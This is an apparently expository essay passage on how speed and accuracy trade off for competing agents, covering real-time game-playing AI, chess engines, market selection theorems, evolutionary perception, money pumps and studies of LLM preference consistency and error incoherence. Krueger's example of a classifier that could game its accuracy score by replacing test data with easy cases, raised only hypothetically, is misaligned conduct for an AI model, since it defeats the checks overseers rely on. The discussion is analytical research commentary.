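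2. The teacher returns to saved moments from those games and tries other actions with the clock paused or slowed.
3. It drafts written instructions, and Jev tries them at live speed.
4. The teacher revises the draft, and Jev plays a separate set of tasks with the result.
5. The new instructions replace the old ones only if Jev's average score on those tasks goes up.

The lessons are simple, such as releasing the jump button before starting another jump in Mario. In Snake, Jev should keep an escape route open and not chase food into a dead end. After two rounds, Jev's average score on tasks that neither model had practised on rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games. Jev did not get faster, and the teacher took no part in the live games. Producing the instructions cost about $24 in model usage fees.

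Slow analysis alone did not help. When the teacher wrote instructions after one round of studying Jev's failures, without any practice, the average was 13.1, slightly below where it started. Practice by the teacher alone raised it to 14.1, practice by the student alone left it at 13.1, and practice by both raised it to 19.4 in one round. The advice apparently had to be tested both by a player with time to explore and by the one that would have to follow it at speed, although the researchers did not give every version the same amount of practice.

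The instructions also helped other models. StartLux 4B, a small decision model, improved from 12.2 to 25.1 with the same instructions. A larger version improved on average but got worse at Tetris and Temple. The teacher could stop, rewind and replay all of these games, which isn't possible with physical tasks, such as a robot handling a glass.

Astra found a similar solution by itself when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write and run code. In the game with the moving keys, it wrote a script that searches each screenshot for the right key and clicks it within 200 milliseconds. The slow model thus builds a fast program to play for it. Code raised Astra's pass rate on the live games from 9% to 31%, still far below the 75% it reached when the games paused. On the versions that need no quick action, code added only eight points, so most of the gain on the live games came from speed. Such scripts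 are hard to write when a program can't reliably pick out what matters on the screen, or when the model can't prepare for it.

Like the written instructions, the script is a heuristic that the slow model prepared in advance. The fast actor that wins these tests gets much of its skill from a slow reasoner. A contest that gave the slow reasoner no chance to prepare would favour simple reflexes much more.

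### One model that learns when to stop

One model may be enough instead of two. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to decide how long to think. It learned by trial and error in two games, Snake and Frogger (in which a frog has to cross a road). The games kept running while it reasoned, and each change on the board appeared partway through its reasoning, so it could revise its plan. The researchers gave it plenty of time per step at first, then gradually reduced it.

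They then compared it with two other versions of the same model, one trained only in games that paused while it reasoned and one that had to act at every step, however little it had reasoned. The table gives their results on a Frogger task that none of them had practised, with only 50 tokens per step.

| How the model learned | Won | Lost by acting too late | Lost by a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
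| In games that waited | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| With a fixed limit on thinking | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| In games that kept moving | 69% | 19% | 12% |

The model trained in games that waited for its moves never chose a wrong move, but it acted too late to win any games. The model with a fixed limit on its reasoning always acted in time, but lost three games in four through bad moves. The winning model made some late moves and some bad ones. Even under the tightest time limit, it matched or beat a fourth version, which acted without reasoning and was the fastest.

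Schneider and colleagues also built a version of AgileThinker from the same small model. On tasks outside the training set, it earned on average 18% of the possible reward, while their single model earned 83%. This qualifies the finding that combined systems do best. But the parts of that AgileThinker had trained only in games that waited for each move, so the gap may be due more to practice under a clock than to the number of models. Nobody has yet trained both designs under a clock and compared them.

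Through practice, the single model has learned roughly when to keep thinking and when to act. This is a form of metareasoning, though the model doesn't calculate the value of another step of thinking. So far this works for one small model in two simple games, with time measured in tokens, and the training requires control over how fast the environment changes.

### What happened in chess

Chess programs went through a longer version of this contest. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. Its main opponent was Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and judged them with rules that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 a second, using a large neural network to judge positions and pick out promising moves. In a 1,000-game match that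 DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero had the same time on the clock as its opponent, so its win doesn't show that a slower player can beat a faster one. In that time, it examined a thousandth as many positions and judged each one better. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so it is hard to compare how much computing each did.

In September 2020, Stockfish's developers borrowed from the winner and released a version that judges positions with a neural network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. The new version played considerably better than the old one, although it examined fewer positions a second. It still examined far more than programs built like AlphaZero. The strongest of those, Leela Chess Zero, had won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known contest between chess programs, earlier that year.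 Stockfish won the next season's final and went on winning, and in 2025 it was still the leading engine. Training Stockfish's network takes a great deal of computing, but this happens before the game and uses none of the playing time.

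## Over many rounds, does competition remove the slow or the inaccurate?

An agent in a market starts each round with what it kept from the last, unlike a player of Snake, who starts afresh each game. Small advantages and small errors therefore both compound. Economists have asked since the 1950s whether this process removes people who are wrong.

In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that a firm's survival depends on whether it makes a profit, not on how it arrives at its decisions. Three years later Milton Friedman used the same idea to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, arguing that those that happen to do so will prosper and expand. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later named this the market selection hypothesis. Applied to investors, it means that those with wrong beliefs lose their money to those with right ones.

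Alchian's version was weaker than Friedman's, since a firm only had to do better than its actual competitors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his comparison with a race, in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Selection can only favor agents that exist, and none of them is an ideal reasoner.

### A bet on a biased coin

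Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker takes bets on it at even odds. Each agent divides all its money between heads and tails in proportion to the chance it gives each. An agent that believes heads has a 55% chance puts 55% of its money on heads and 45% on tails. The winning part doubles and the rest is lost, so the agent's wealth grows by 10% after heads and shrinks by 10% after tails. Gamblers call this way of betting the Kelly rule, and an agent that follows it with correct beliefs gets the fastest possible growth in the long run.

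Because each bet multiplies the agent's wealth, logarithms are the natural measure of growth. For an agent that gives heads a probability of q,

growth per bet = 0.6 × ln(2q) + 0.4 × ln(2(1 − q)).

The table compares three agents. The third column shows what €1 becomes after 500 bets if exactly 300 of them come up heads.

| Belief in heads | Growth per bet | €1 after 500 bets | Growth in the same time with twice as many bets |
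|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 0.0201 | €23,600 | 0.0403 |
| 55% | 0.0150 | €1,850 | 0.0301 |
| 70% | −0.0024 | €0.29 | −0.0049 |

If the 55% agent bets twice as often as the accurate one, it grows by 0.0301 while the accurate one grows by 0.0201. It needs only about 34% more bets to overtake the accurate agent. Betting more often only makes the 70% agent lose money faster. Speed multiplies whatever an agent gains or loses on each bet, so it helps only agents that are accurate enough to make a profit. In this game, an agent loses money if its belief is above a limit of just over 69%.

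To find how much an error costs, subtract the growth of the agent with belief q from that of the accurate one. The factors of 2 cancel, which leaves

gap per bet = 0.6 × ln(0.6/q) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a set of beliefs is from the truth. In general, if outcome s has a true probability p(s) and the agent believes q(s), then

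D(p‖q) = sum over outcomes s of p(s) × ln[p(s)/q(s)].

The gap is zero when the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. It is 0.0051 for the 55% agent and 0.0226 for the 70% agent, so doubling the error makes the gap about four times as large. Tiny errors create almost no gap, so an agent that believes 59% could make up for its error by placing about 1% more bets.

Luck also hides small errors for a long time. If the accurate agent and the 55% agent bet equally often on the same coin, the less accurate one is still ahead about 30% of the time after 100 bets and about 6% of the time after 1,000. If a coin with a different bias replaced the old one every 100 bets, selection would have little time to favor agents that knew any particular coin's bias.

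### When traders bet against each other

The bookmaker offers the same odds forever and never runs out of money, whereas in a market the money comes from other traders. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a simple market in which traders can buy two kinds of ticket each round. One pays €1 if a coin lands heads, and the other pays €1 if it lands tails. If all the traders save the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the tickets according to their beliefs, the price of a heads ticket is the average probability they give to heads, weighted by wealth.

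Suppose two traders have equal wealth, and one believes the chance of heads is 60% while the other believes it is 70%. The heads ticket costs 65 cents. If the coin lands heads, the second trader's share of the wealth rises from 50% to about 54%, and if it lands tails, the share falls to about 43%. These shares equal the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the 70% hypothesis, starting from even odds. Wealth moves between the traders as an ideal reasoner's confidence would move between their hypotheses, even though neither trader revises a belief.

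In the long run, the trader whose beliefs diverge least from the truth ends up with all the wealth, and the price matches that trader's belief. If that trader believes an event has a 55% chance, the price settles at 55 cents and stays there even if the true probability is different.

Here, speed hurts the less accurate trader. If a 55% trader and a 60% trader start with equal wealth, the price is 57.5 cents, and the less accurate one loses about 0.4% of its wealth a round in logarithmic terms. Trading with the same opponent twice as often doubles the loss. The fast agent overtook the accurate one earlier only because a third party kept offering both of them odds in their favor. A fast trader in a real market needs a similar opportunity, such as a price that is out of date for a fraction of a second.

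### What the theorems assume

The theorems about market selection differ mainly in what they assume about saving and about what people can bet on.

In 1992 Blume and Easley considered traders who all follow the same savings rule. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth in the next round, as the accurate agent does with the coin, end up with all the wealth. But if nobody bets this way, the winner need not be the trader with the most accurate beliefs. If someone knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time but never stakes more than 2% of their wealth, their wealth grows at a rate of only 0.0038 a bet, about a quarter of the 55% agent's rate. Someone with the same knowledge who stakes everything each time, to maximise expected wealth, goes bankrupt the first time the coin lands tails.

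*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) models traders who choose how much to save and who all have the same discount factor, the weight they give to consumption next round compared with now. In this model, the traders who predict accurately prosper and drive out the others.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a much wider class of economies and allowed discount factors to differ. They assume that:

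- Markets are complete, so traders can bet on every possible outcome.
- The total amount available to consume stays between fixed limits.
- Each trader maximises the expected value of present and future consumption, given their own beliefs, and values each extra unit less than the one before.

When the same random process repeats each round, as with the coin, a trader's fate depends on a survival index:

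index = ln(discount factor) − D(p‖q).

Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually consumes almost nothing, whatever their attitude to risk. Traders give up consumption in futures they consider practically impossible in exchange for more in the futures they expect. Over enough rounds, almost every future that a mistaken trader expects fails to happen, so the accurate trader ends up with almost all the consumption.

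Patience can make up for inaccuracy. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.0513. A trader who believes 55% but has a discount factor of 0.96 has a higher index, −0.0459, and wins. The trader who believes 70% would need a discount factor above 0.972 to win.

These theorems assume that everyone trades at the same moment each round, so no order arrives late. Where their assumptions hold, competition removes inaccurate agents, but the theorems give no reason to think it removes slow ones.

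The closest Blume and Easley come to studying speed is comparing how fast traders learn. Their Bayesian traders all eventually discover the truth but have different numbers of unknown quantities to estimate. Those with more to estimate learn more slowly and lose their share of the market to the others. If a trader has one extra quantity to estimate, its wealth relative to a faster learner's falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so after 10,000 rounds it has shrunk by a factor of about a hundred.

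Open-mindedness, one of the ideal reasoner's virtues, can therefore be a disadvantage in a market when a rival starts with narrower assumptions that happen to be right. If those assumptions are wrong, the rival does far worse. A permanent error of five percentage points about the coin would leave it worse off by a factor of more than 10^20 over the same 10,000 rounds.

### How traders with wrong beliefs survive

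Complete markets are a strong assumption, because people often cannot bet against a belief they know to be false. Blume and Easley give an example with two traders who can put their savings into only one asset. The asset doubles their money every round. The first trader knows this, but the second believes it triples their money. With the preferences Blume and Easley chose, the first trader saves a quarter of their wealth each round, and the second, who expects more from saving, saves three eighths. They start with equal wealth, but by the tenth round the accurate trader has only about 2.5% of their combined wealth.

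The optimist wins by saving more, and the accurate trader has no way to profit from the optimist's mistake. A ticket that paid only when the return was two would let the accurate trader take the optimist's money. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* includes a version of the example in which adding such tickets reverses the result. Tarek Coury and Emanuela Sciubba later showed that, whatever the traders' discount factors, incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never converge on the truth.

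An earlier challenge came from De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*. They studied traders who misjudge how much returns vary and so take too much risk. If these traders are too few or too small to affect prices, they can earn higher expected returns than rational investors, and as a group they can come to hold most of the market's wealth.

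The coin example shows how this could happen. The 70% agent gains an average of 8% per bet, while the accurate agent gains 4%. After 100 bets, the 70% agent's wealth, averaged over all possible outcomes, is about 2,200 times its starting wealth. But if 60 of the 100 bets come up heads, as is typical, it has lost 22%. The high average comes from rare sequences with about 78 or more heads, which only one agent in 9,000 gets.

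With infinitely many 70% agents, each betting on a separate coin, some would always be lucky enough to keep the group's total growing by 8% a round. A group of any fixed size would eventually have no agents that lucky. Blume and Easley object that De Long and colleagues let the number of traders go to infinity before looking at the long run, although real economies have a finite number of traders. They also point out that traders in the model don't affect prices. If overconfident traders dominated a market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders might profit by betting against them.

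The objection seems right about the long-run outcome, but it matters less over the next hundred rounds, when a large group of reckless agents can be well ahead of a careful one.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) showed in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that traders' survival and their influence on prices are separate, and that irrational traders can move prices significantly even when their share of the wealth is negligible. Kogan and colleagues later found that the effect depends on how much traders' shares of consumption fluctuate, not on how large those shares are. For example, a trader who owns almost nothing today but would own a great deal after a crash could affect what others pay now for protection against one.

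Sustained economic growth also weakens selection for accurate beliefs. Some traders' enjoyment of extra consumption falls only slowly as they consume more. They are more willing to wait for a richer future, so they may save enough to outlast traders with more accurate beliefs.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found in 1999 that a firm that perfectly maximises the expected value of its dividends will eventually go bankrupt. It pays out everything above a certain reserve, and at some point a run of losses is long enough to exhaust that reserve. A firm that pays its owners less than they would like has some chance of lasting forever.

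### Does it pay to see the truth?

In biology, some researchers go further and argue that trying to see the truth is itself a handicap. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues compare a strategy that estimates the true state of the world with one that seeks only the highest expected fitness, meaning success at surviving and reproducing. They prove that the second strategy consistently does better, assuming that perception involves inferring the state of an objective world. Its advantage grows with the number of different perceptions the organism can have.

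In a simple example, an animal chooses between two ponds, each equally likely to have any water level from 1 to 6. Too little water is useless and too much is dangerous, so the six levels are worth 0, 2, 5, 5, 2 and 0. The animal sees each pond only as red or green. If red means levels 1 to 3 and green means 4 to 6, the colours track the water level but don't help the animal choose, because ponds of either colour are worth 2.33 on average. If green means 3 or 4 and red means everything else, the animal can't tell a drought from a flood, but it can pick a green pond whenever there is one, and it averages 3.22.

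The theorem is a problem for agents that act on their single best guess about the world. It doesn't mean that evolution would favour a rough agent over an ideal reasoner, because the ideal reasoner picks the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a mushroom is 90% likely to be edible, and eating it gains 1 if it is and loses 100 if it isn't. An agent that acts on the most likely state of the world eats the mushroom, which has an expected value of −9.1. The ideal reasoner leaves it alone, as would an agent that cared only about fitness.

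Hoffman has also run thousands of computer simulations in which organisms that perceived only fitness outcompeted those that perceived only truth. The science writer Michael Shermer (2015) has doubts, and asks how a more accurate perception of reality could fail to be adaptive. The pond example gives one answer, since an animal with few colours is limited in what it can use them to distinguish. But an example often used to illustrate the theory partly supports Shermer. Males of one beetle species look for mates that are big, brown, shiny and dimpled, so some mount discarded beer bottles until they die. This rule worked until people started throwing away bottles. More accurate perception might have saved the beetles after that, though it might also have required more resources in the old environment.

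Accurate perception is also more useful to an animal with several needs. An animal that can see the water level in a pond can use it to judge whether the pond is good for drinking and whether it is shallow enough to wade across. If the animal sees only a colour that marks the best ponds for drinking, the colour doesn't help it find a place to cross.

Philosophers have offered more modest cases of useful error. In a discussion of Hoffman's claim on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), one contributor recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and so flees in time. The contributor also cites Adrienne Prettyman's work on real distortions in human vision that make it easier to tell things apart. These errors consistently lean in a useful direction, and the perceiver can still be right about most of its surroundings.

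The argument so far concerns accuracy, so a separate one is needed to show that speed is an advantage. The two animals at the ponds decide equally fast, and the one with the better colours would still win if both had unlimited time. Mark and colleagues (2010), who include Hoffman, compare perception to the icons on a computer desktop, which hide how the machine works. They accept that such an interface can save time and energy, but do not consider this its main advantage.

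### Costly optimisers and cheap imitators

That argument has to include the cost of thinking. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, complains that economists tend to overlook it. In 1980 he had used a model of costly optimisers and cheap imitators to show how this cost can affect selection.

A simplified version needs only two numbers. Everyone could earn 1 per round by making the best choice. Optimisers find it by thinking, which costs them 0.1. Imitators copy someone at random and pay nothing, but their choices get worse as more people imitate, because they increasingly copy other imitators. If x is the share of imitators, then

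optimiser's payoff = 1 − 0.1,

imitator's payoff = 1 − 0.4x.

An imitator loses 0.4x, where x is the share of imitators in the population, and an optimiser loses 0.1. Imitators therefore become more common when they make up less than 25% of the population and rarer when they make up more, so the population settles at 25% imitators and 75% optimisers. For example, an imitator loses 0.04 when 10% of the population imitates and 0.2 when half does.

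At that point everyone earns 0.9, the same as they would with no imitators. The population as a whole would do best with half as many imitators, but at that level imitators still earn more than optimisers, so imitation keeps spreading. If thinking cost a fifth as much, only 5% would imitate. If it cost more than 0.4, the optimisers would disappear and the imitators would have only each other to copy.

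In Conlisk's own model, the best choice keeps shifting at random, and imitators lose out because they adjust towards what others chose earlier and so lag behind. The simplified version replaces all this with the fixed number 0.4. The 75% therefore results from the numbers chosen and is not a prediction about any real population, but in both versions thinkers and imitators can coexist indefinitely.

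If the 0.1 stands for time spent thinking, the imitators in this model are fast and the optimisers are slow, so the model is a better guide to competition between fast and slow agents than the market theorems are. Neither side wins outright in the model, because the fast agents copy the slow agents' answers and would lose them if the slow agents disappeared.

### One type or a mixture?

Selection can end with one type or several, depending mostly on how a type's advantage changes as it becomes more common. With the bookmaker, an agent's growth rate is the same whether it has 1% of the wealth or 99%, so the type that grows fastest takes over. In Conlisk's model, each type does best when it is rare, so several types can survive.

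Information that costs money works in a similar way. If market prices already reveal everything informed traders know, no one has a reason to pay for information that anyone can read from the prices. Sciubba (2005) found that uninformed traders survive in a market where informed traders have to pay for their information. Mailath and Sandroni (2000), in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, also found that how traders gather information affects their chances of survival, and that the effect depends on the kind of information.

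Several types can also survive because they are tied. In the coin market, a trader who believes 50% and one who believes about 69.5% are equally far from the truth by the Kullback-Leibler measure. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in such a tie neither trader ever wins for good. Each has nearly all the wealth at some times and almost none at others, and the price keeps wandering between 50 and 69.5 cents. The tie has to be exact, because if either trader's belief moved a little closer to the true 60%, that trader would eventually own everything.

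In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, Massari describes a more robust mixture. When traders err in opposite directions, the average of their beliefs can be more accurate than any one trader's, but ordinary market selection removes this benefit by giving all the wealth to the best trader. Massari lets some traders lean towards the market's consensus without working out exactly what it reveals. Under certain conditions, traders with different biases then survive together, and prices are more accurate than the best individual's beliefs.

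Fast and slow agents can coexist if they live off different opportunities. Suppose there are 100 agents, and each round brings short-lived opportunities worth 30 in total, which only fast agents can catch. Slow agents work on problems that can wait, and earn 1 each. Ten fast agents would earn 3 each, so their number would grow. Sixty would earn half as much as the slow agents, so their number would shrink. The population settles at 30 fast agents and 70 slow ones, where both kinds earn 1 each. If the fast agents could also solve the problems that can wait, just as well and sooner, the slow agents would earn nothing.

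## Will more capable AI come closer to the ideal reasoner?

Traders with wrong beliefs often lose money to traders with accurate ones, so competition may push agents towards the ideal reasoner even if they start far from it. If capable AI systems end up close to the ideal, fast, less accurate agents will be a temporary stage, and forecasters can predict later systems by working out what an ideal reasoner would do. Otherwise, forecasters need to know how those systems will still differ from the ideal.

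### The money pump

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems able to improve themselves would make themselves more rational. An irrational choice wastes something the system values, so a system that can rewrite its own program has a reason to remove whatever causes such choices.

The money-pump argument gives an example of such waste. Suppose an agent prefers a trip to Athens to one to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo, and Cairo to Athens. It will always pay €1 to exchange a ticket for one it prefers. It holds a ticket to Athens when it meets a dealer:

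1. The agent hands over the Athens ticket and €1 for the Cairo ticket.
2. It hands over the Cairo ticket and €1 for the Berlin ticket.
3. It hands over the Berlin ticket and €1 for the Athens ticket.

The agent now has its first ticket back and €3 less. If it starts with €300 and never notices, it will have no money left after a hundred rounds. An agent that ranks the trips from best to worst is safe from this cycle, because each exchange moves it up the ranking until there is nothing better to buy.

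How much pressure this puts on a real agent depends on how often dealers exploit it and how much they take. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 exchanges a year, and the delay from checking each one for circles costs it 1 cent. Checking then costs €100 a year. If one dealer a year discovers the circle and takes €30 before the agent notices, the agent does better not to check. If four dealers a year do this, the agent loses €120, so it does better to check.

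A pump isn't worth running if each exchange costs the dealer €1.20 in time and fees, because the dealer then loses money on every round. If the dealer is slow, the agent's tastes may also change before the third exchange. The agent can protect itself without changing its preferences by refusing to buy back anything it has just given up. In the example, this heuristic limits its loss to €2.

On this argument, we should therefore expect consistent preferences mainly where other agents search for mistakes and can exploit them quickly and cheaply, as in a market full of fast AI traders. Even there, money pumps would eliminate only circular preferences. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still hold false beliefs or think too slowly.

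### Does rationality come with capability?

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, machine learning researcher Krueger (2019) discusses the idea that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable, which he suspects is wrong in general. One of his examples is a program trained to classify data as accurately as possible. Some cases are ambiguous, so even the best predictions will not all be right. If the program's only goal were a high accuracy score, it would replace the test data with easy cases whenever it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs do not do this.

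Krueger thinks rationality may be largely a design choice. Engineers can build a system that looks only one step ahead or considers only a narrow set of hypotheses, and more computing power won't necessarily remove those limits. He compares self-improvement to counting. Someone who keeps adding one never reaches infinity, and an imperfect agent that keeps improving itself might likewise never cross certain limits.

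But AI systems can sometimes get around their limits. The discussion under *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* includes the example of a simulated robot that had no lasting memory and apparently stored information in the position of its arms. Krueger also takes seriously the possibility that training produces a goal-seeking process in a system not designed to have one, because such a process may be the simplest solution to a complicated task.

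A commenter gives an example of how self-improvement could remove an error the agent cannot see. Suppose an agent is unshakeably certain that 51 is a prime number. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to build in this belief, since it expects any good reasoner to reach it independently. The successor then finds that 51 is 3 × 17. But the agent is otherwise perfectly rational, so the example is weak evidence about a system with many interacting faults.

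Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the same discussion that advanced agents would probably be rational, but rejected one common argument for it. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Shah called the theorem vacuous here because, with enough freedom in choosing the function, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a machine that always answers "no" maximises a function that awards a point for every "no".

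Shah's own argument is that the people who build AI want to achieve goals, and the only way they know to get AI systems to do what they want is to build ones that pursue goals. They could also build systems that don't pursue goals, such as Google Maps. Krueger agreed that these incentives were a bigger source of risk than any automatic convergence, but he did not think that pursuing goals well made a system rational. A system might outperform people at nearly everything and still be unable to consider certain hypotheses.

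Part of this dispute is about the word "rational". Shah would say that even a system that cared only about the next hundred-millionth of a second was rational but had strange preferences. His argument from incentives seems the stronger of the two, because AI companies do train their systems to complete long tasks. But it supports a narrower prediction, that later systems will pursue goals competently where their makers want them to. Those systems could still have biases that don't interfere with those goals.

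### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and had the models choose between two at a time. They usually asked each question ten times and varied the order of the options, because a model does not always give the same answer.

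If a model chose at random between each pair of outcomes, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Circles became rarer as models became more capable, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the sets formed one. But 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of just under 1% would leave about 200,000 circles. At that rate, a dealer who tried sets at random would find a circle after about a hundred attempts. Many of these circles probably involve outcomes that the model ranks almost equally, so the dealer could charge only a little for each exchange.

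Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a utility function could predict the choices. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for varying answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1, and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The larger the model, the better the fitted function predicted choices that the researchers had held back. Larger models also valued a gamble at closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as the ideal reasoner would.

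On one measure the larger models moved away from the ideal. The researchers offered a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. The answers of larger models fitted a hyperbolic curve better, which is also how people tend to value delayed rewards. A simple curve of this kind is

value now = amount / (1 + months of delay).

An agent that follows this discounting rule prefers €100 today, worth 100, to €150 next month, worth 75. If both payments are a year further away, it prefers the €150, worth 10.7, to the €100, worth 7.7. It will therefore choose to wait, then change its mind when the €100 is due, and a dealer could charge it for both decisions.

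Nearly all this evidence comes from asking models what they prefer. When the researchers posed open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, so predictions that treated them as perfect maximisers would have been wrong in more than a third of cases.

Later work finds the same contrast between answers and actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices, but the paper still reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites two studies with similar results. Yamin and colleagues found only moderate consistency between what models say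 they prefer and what they choose. Huang and colleagues found that different models state almost identical values but often act against them.

A model's measured preferences can also vary with the setting. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed when they translated the questions or embedded them in software records. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment context. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single stable utility measured in dollars could reproduce the numbers models give when judging other people's preferences, and found that those numbers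 can conflict.

A consistent ranking is also weak evidence of rationality, since even a shop's price list ranks goods consistently. The ideal reasoner model therefore predicts fairly well which of two described outcomes a large AI model will pick, but much less reliably what it will do in the middle of a task.

### Do capable models fail in a consistent way?

An ideal reasoner with the wrong goal would pursue that goal every time. If a model's failures vary from one attempt to the next, this picture fits it badly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting errors into bias and variance, as statisticians do when they compare simple rules with regression. Here the variance comes from putting the same question to the same model again, usually at least 30 times. Their measure is

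error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long. A model that always answers 110 has an error-incoherence of 0, because all its error is bias. A model whose answers scatter evenly around 100 has an error-incoherence of 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks were also harder, so to account for this the researchers compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were less consistent than those with shorter reasoning, but about equally accurate.

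The questions themselves could also explain that difference. A question may have only one answer that a short argument can support, but several that a long argument can. Long attempts at such a question would vary more even if longer reasoning did not make the model less reliable.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, and these results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these models got larger.

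A model can improve even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose that as a model grows, its bias² falls from 4 to 1 and its variance falls from 12 to 4. Its total error drops from 16 to 5, but its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 75% to 80%.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a model with almost no error of either kind could have a high incoherence score and still pursue a harmful goal very effectively, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The post adds that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the small imitators' bias came from a lack of ability, not from having the wrong goal. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

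In a reply, the paper's team accepted some of the first post's criticism. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues had concluded that incoherence increasingly dominates failures as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer. That is a reasonable description of the models they tested, and it gives forecasters a reason to expect repeated attempts at a hard task to differ. But it can't show how often a much more capable system would fail, or whether its rare failures would be directed at the same goal.

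### What more computing power buys

Extra computing can remove much of this randomness. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. For an average of n answers,

error = bias² + variance / n.

With a bias² of 4 and a variance of 12, one answer has an error of 16. Averaging four answers reduces the error to 7, and averaging 32 reduces it to about 4.4. The error never falls below 4, however many answers the agent averages. An agent with enough machines to produce all the answers at once can become more accurate without becoming much slower.

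Averaging works only before the agent acts. A trader can average 32 forecasts before placing an order, but can't place 32 different orders and keep the average result. Letting models reason longer also improved their performance on the science questions, and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

More computing power therefore brings an agent closer to the best answer on a task that stays the same. A contest is different because rivals can buy the same computers. In the stopping model, thinking improves an answer at rate k and opportunities expire at rate λ. Suppose both rates start at 1, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and everyone's computers become up to a hundred times faster. The table shows how accurate an agent is if it always stops thinking at the best moment.

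| Computer speed | Opportunities expire because the world changes | Half because of the world, half because of rivals | Only because rivals take them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 times faster | 95% | 82% | 75% |
| 100 times faster | 99.5% | 83% | 75% |

In the middle column, the world and rivals account for equal shares of the lost opportunities only at the original speed. As the rivals speed up, their share grows, and accuracy never rises above about 83%. In the last column, everyone acts a hundred times sooner and makes just as many mistakes as before. An agent that got the faster computer before its rivals would do much better until they caught up.

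Rivals also become harder to predict. The surest way to find out what another program will do is to run a copy of it, which takes as much computing as the program itself uses. A faster computer lets an agent do this in time for last year's rivals, but this year's rivals also have faster computers and can do more computing in the same time.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy should therefore fade in work such as proving theorems or designing bridges, where the problem does not get harder when others improve. It should last in trading and other contests where an agent gains by acting before an equally well-equipped opponent. The table assumes that everyone gets faster at the same rate, which real competitors rarely do.

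### Is the ideal a useful model of AI?

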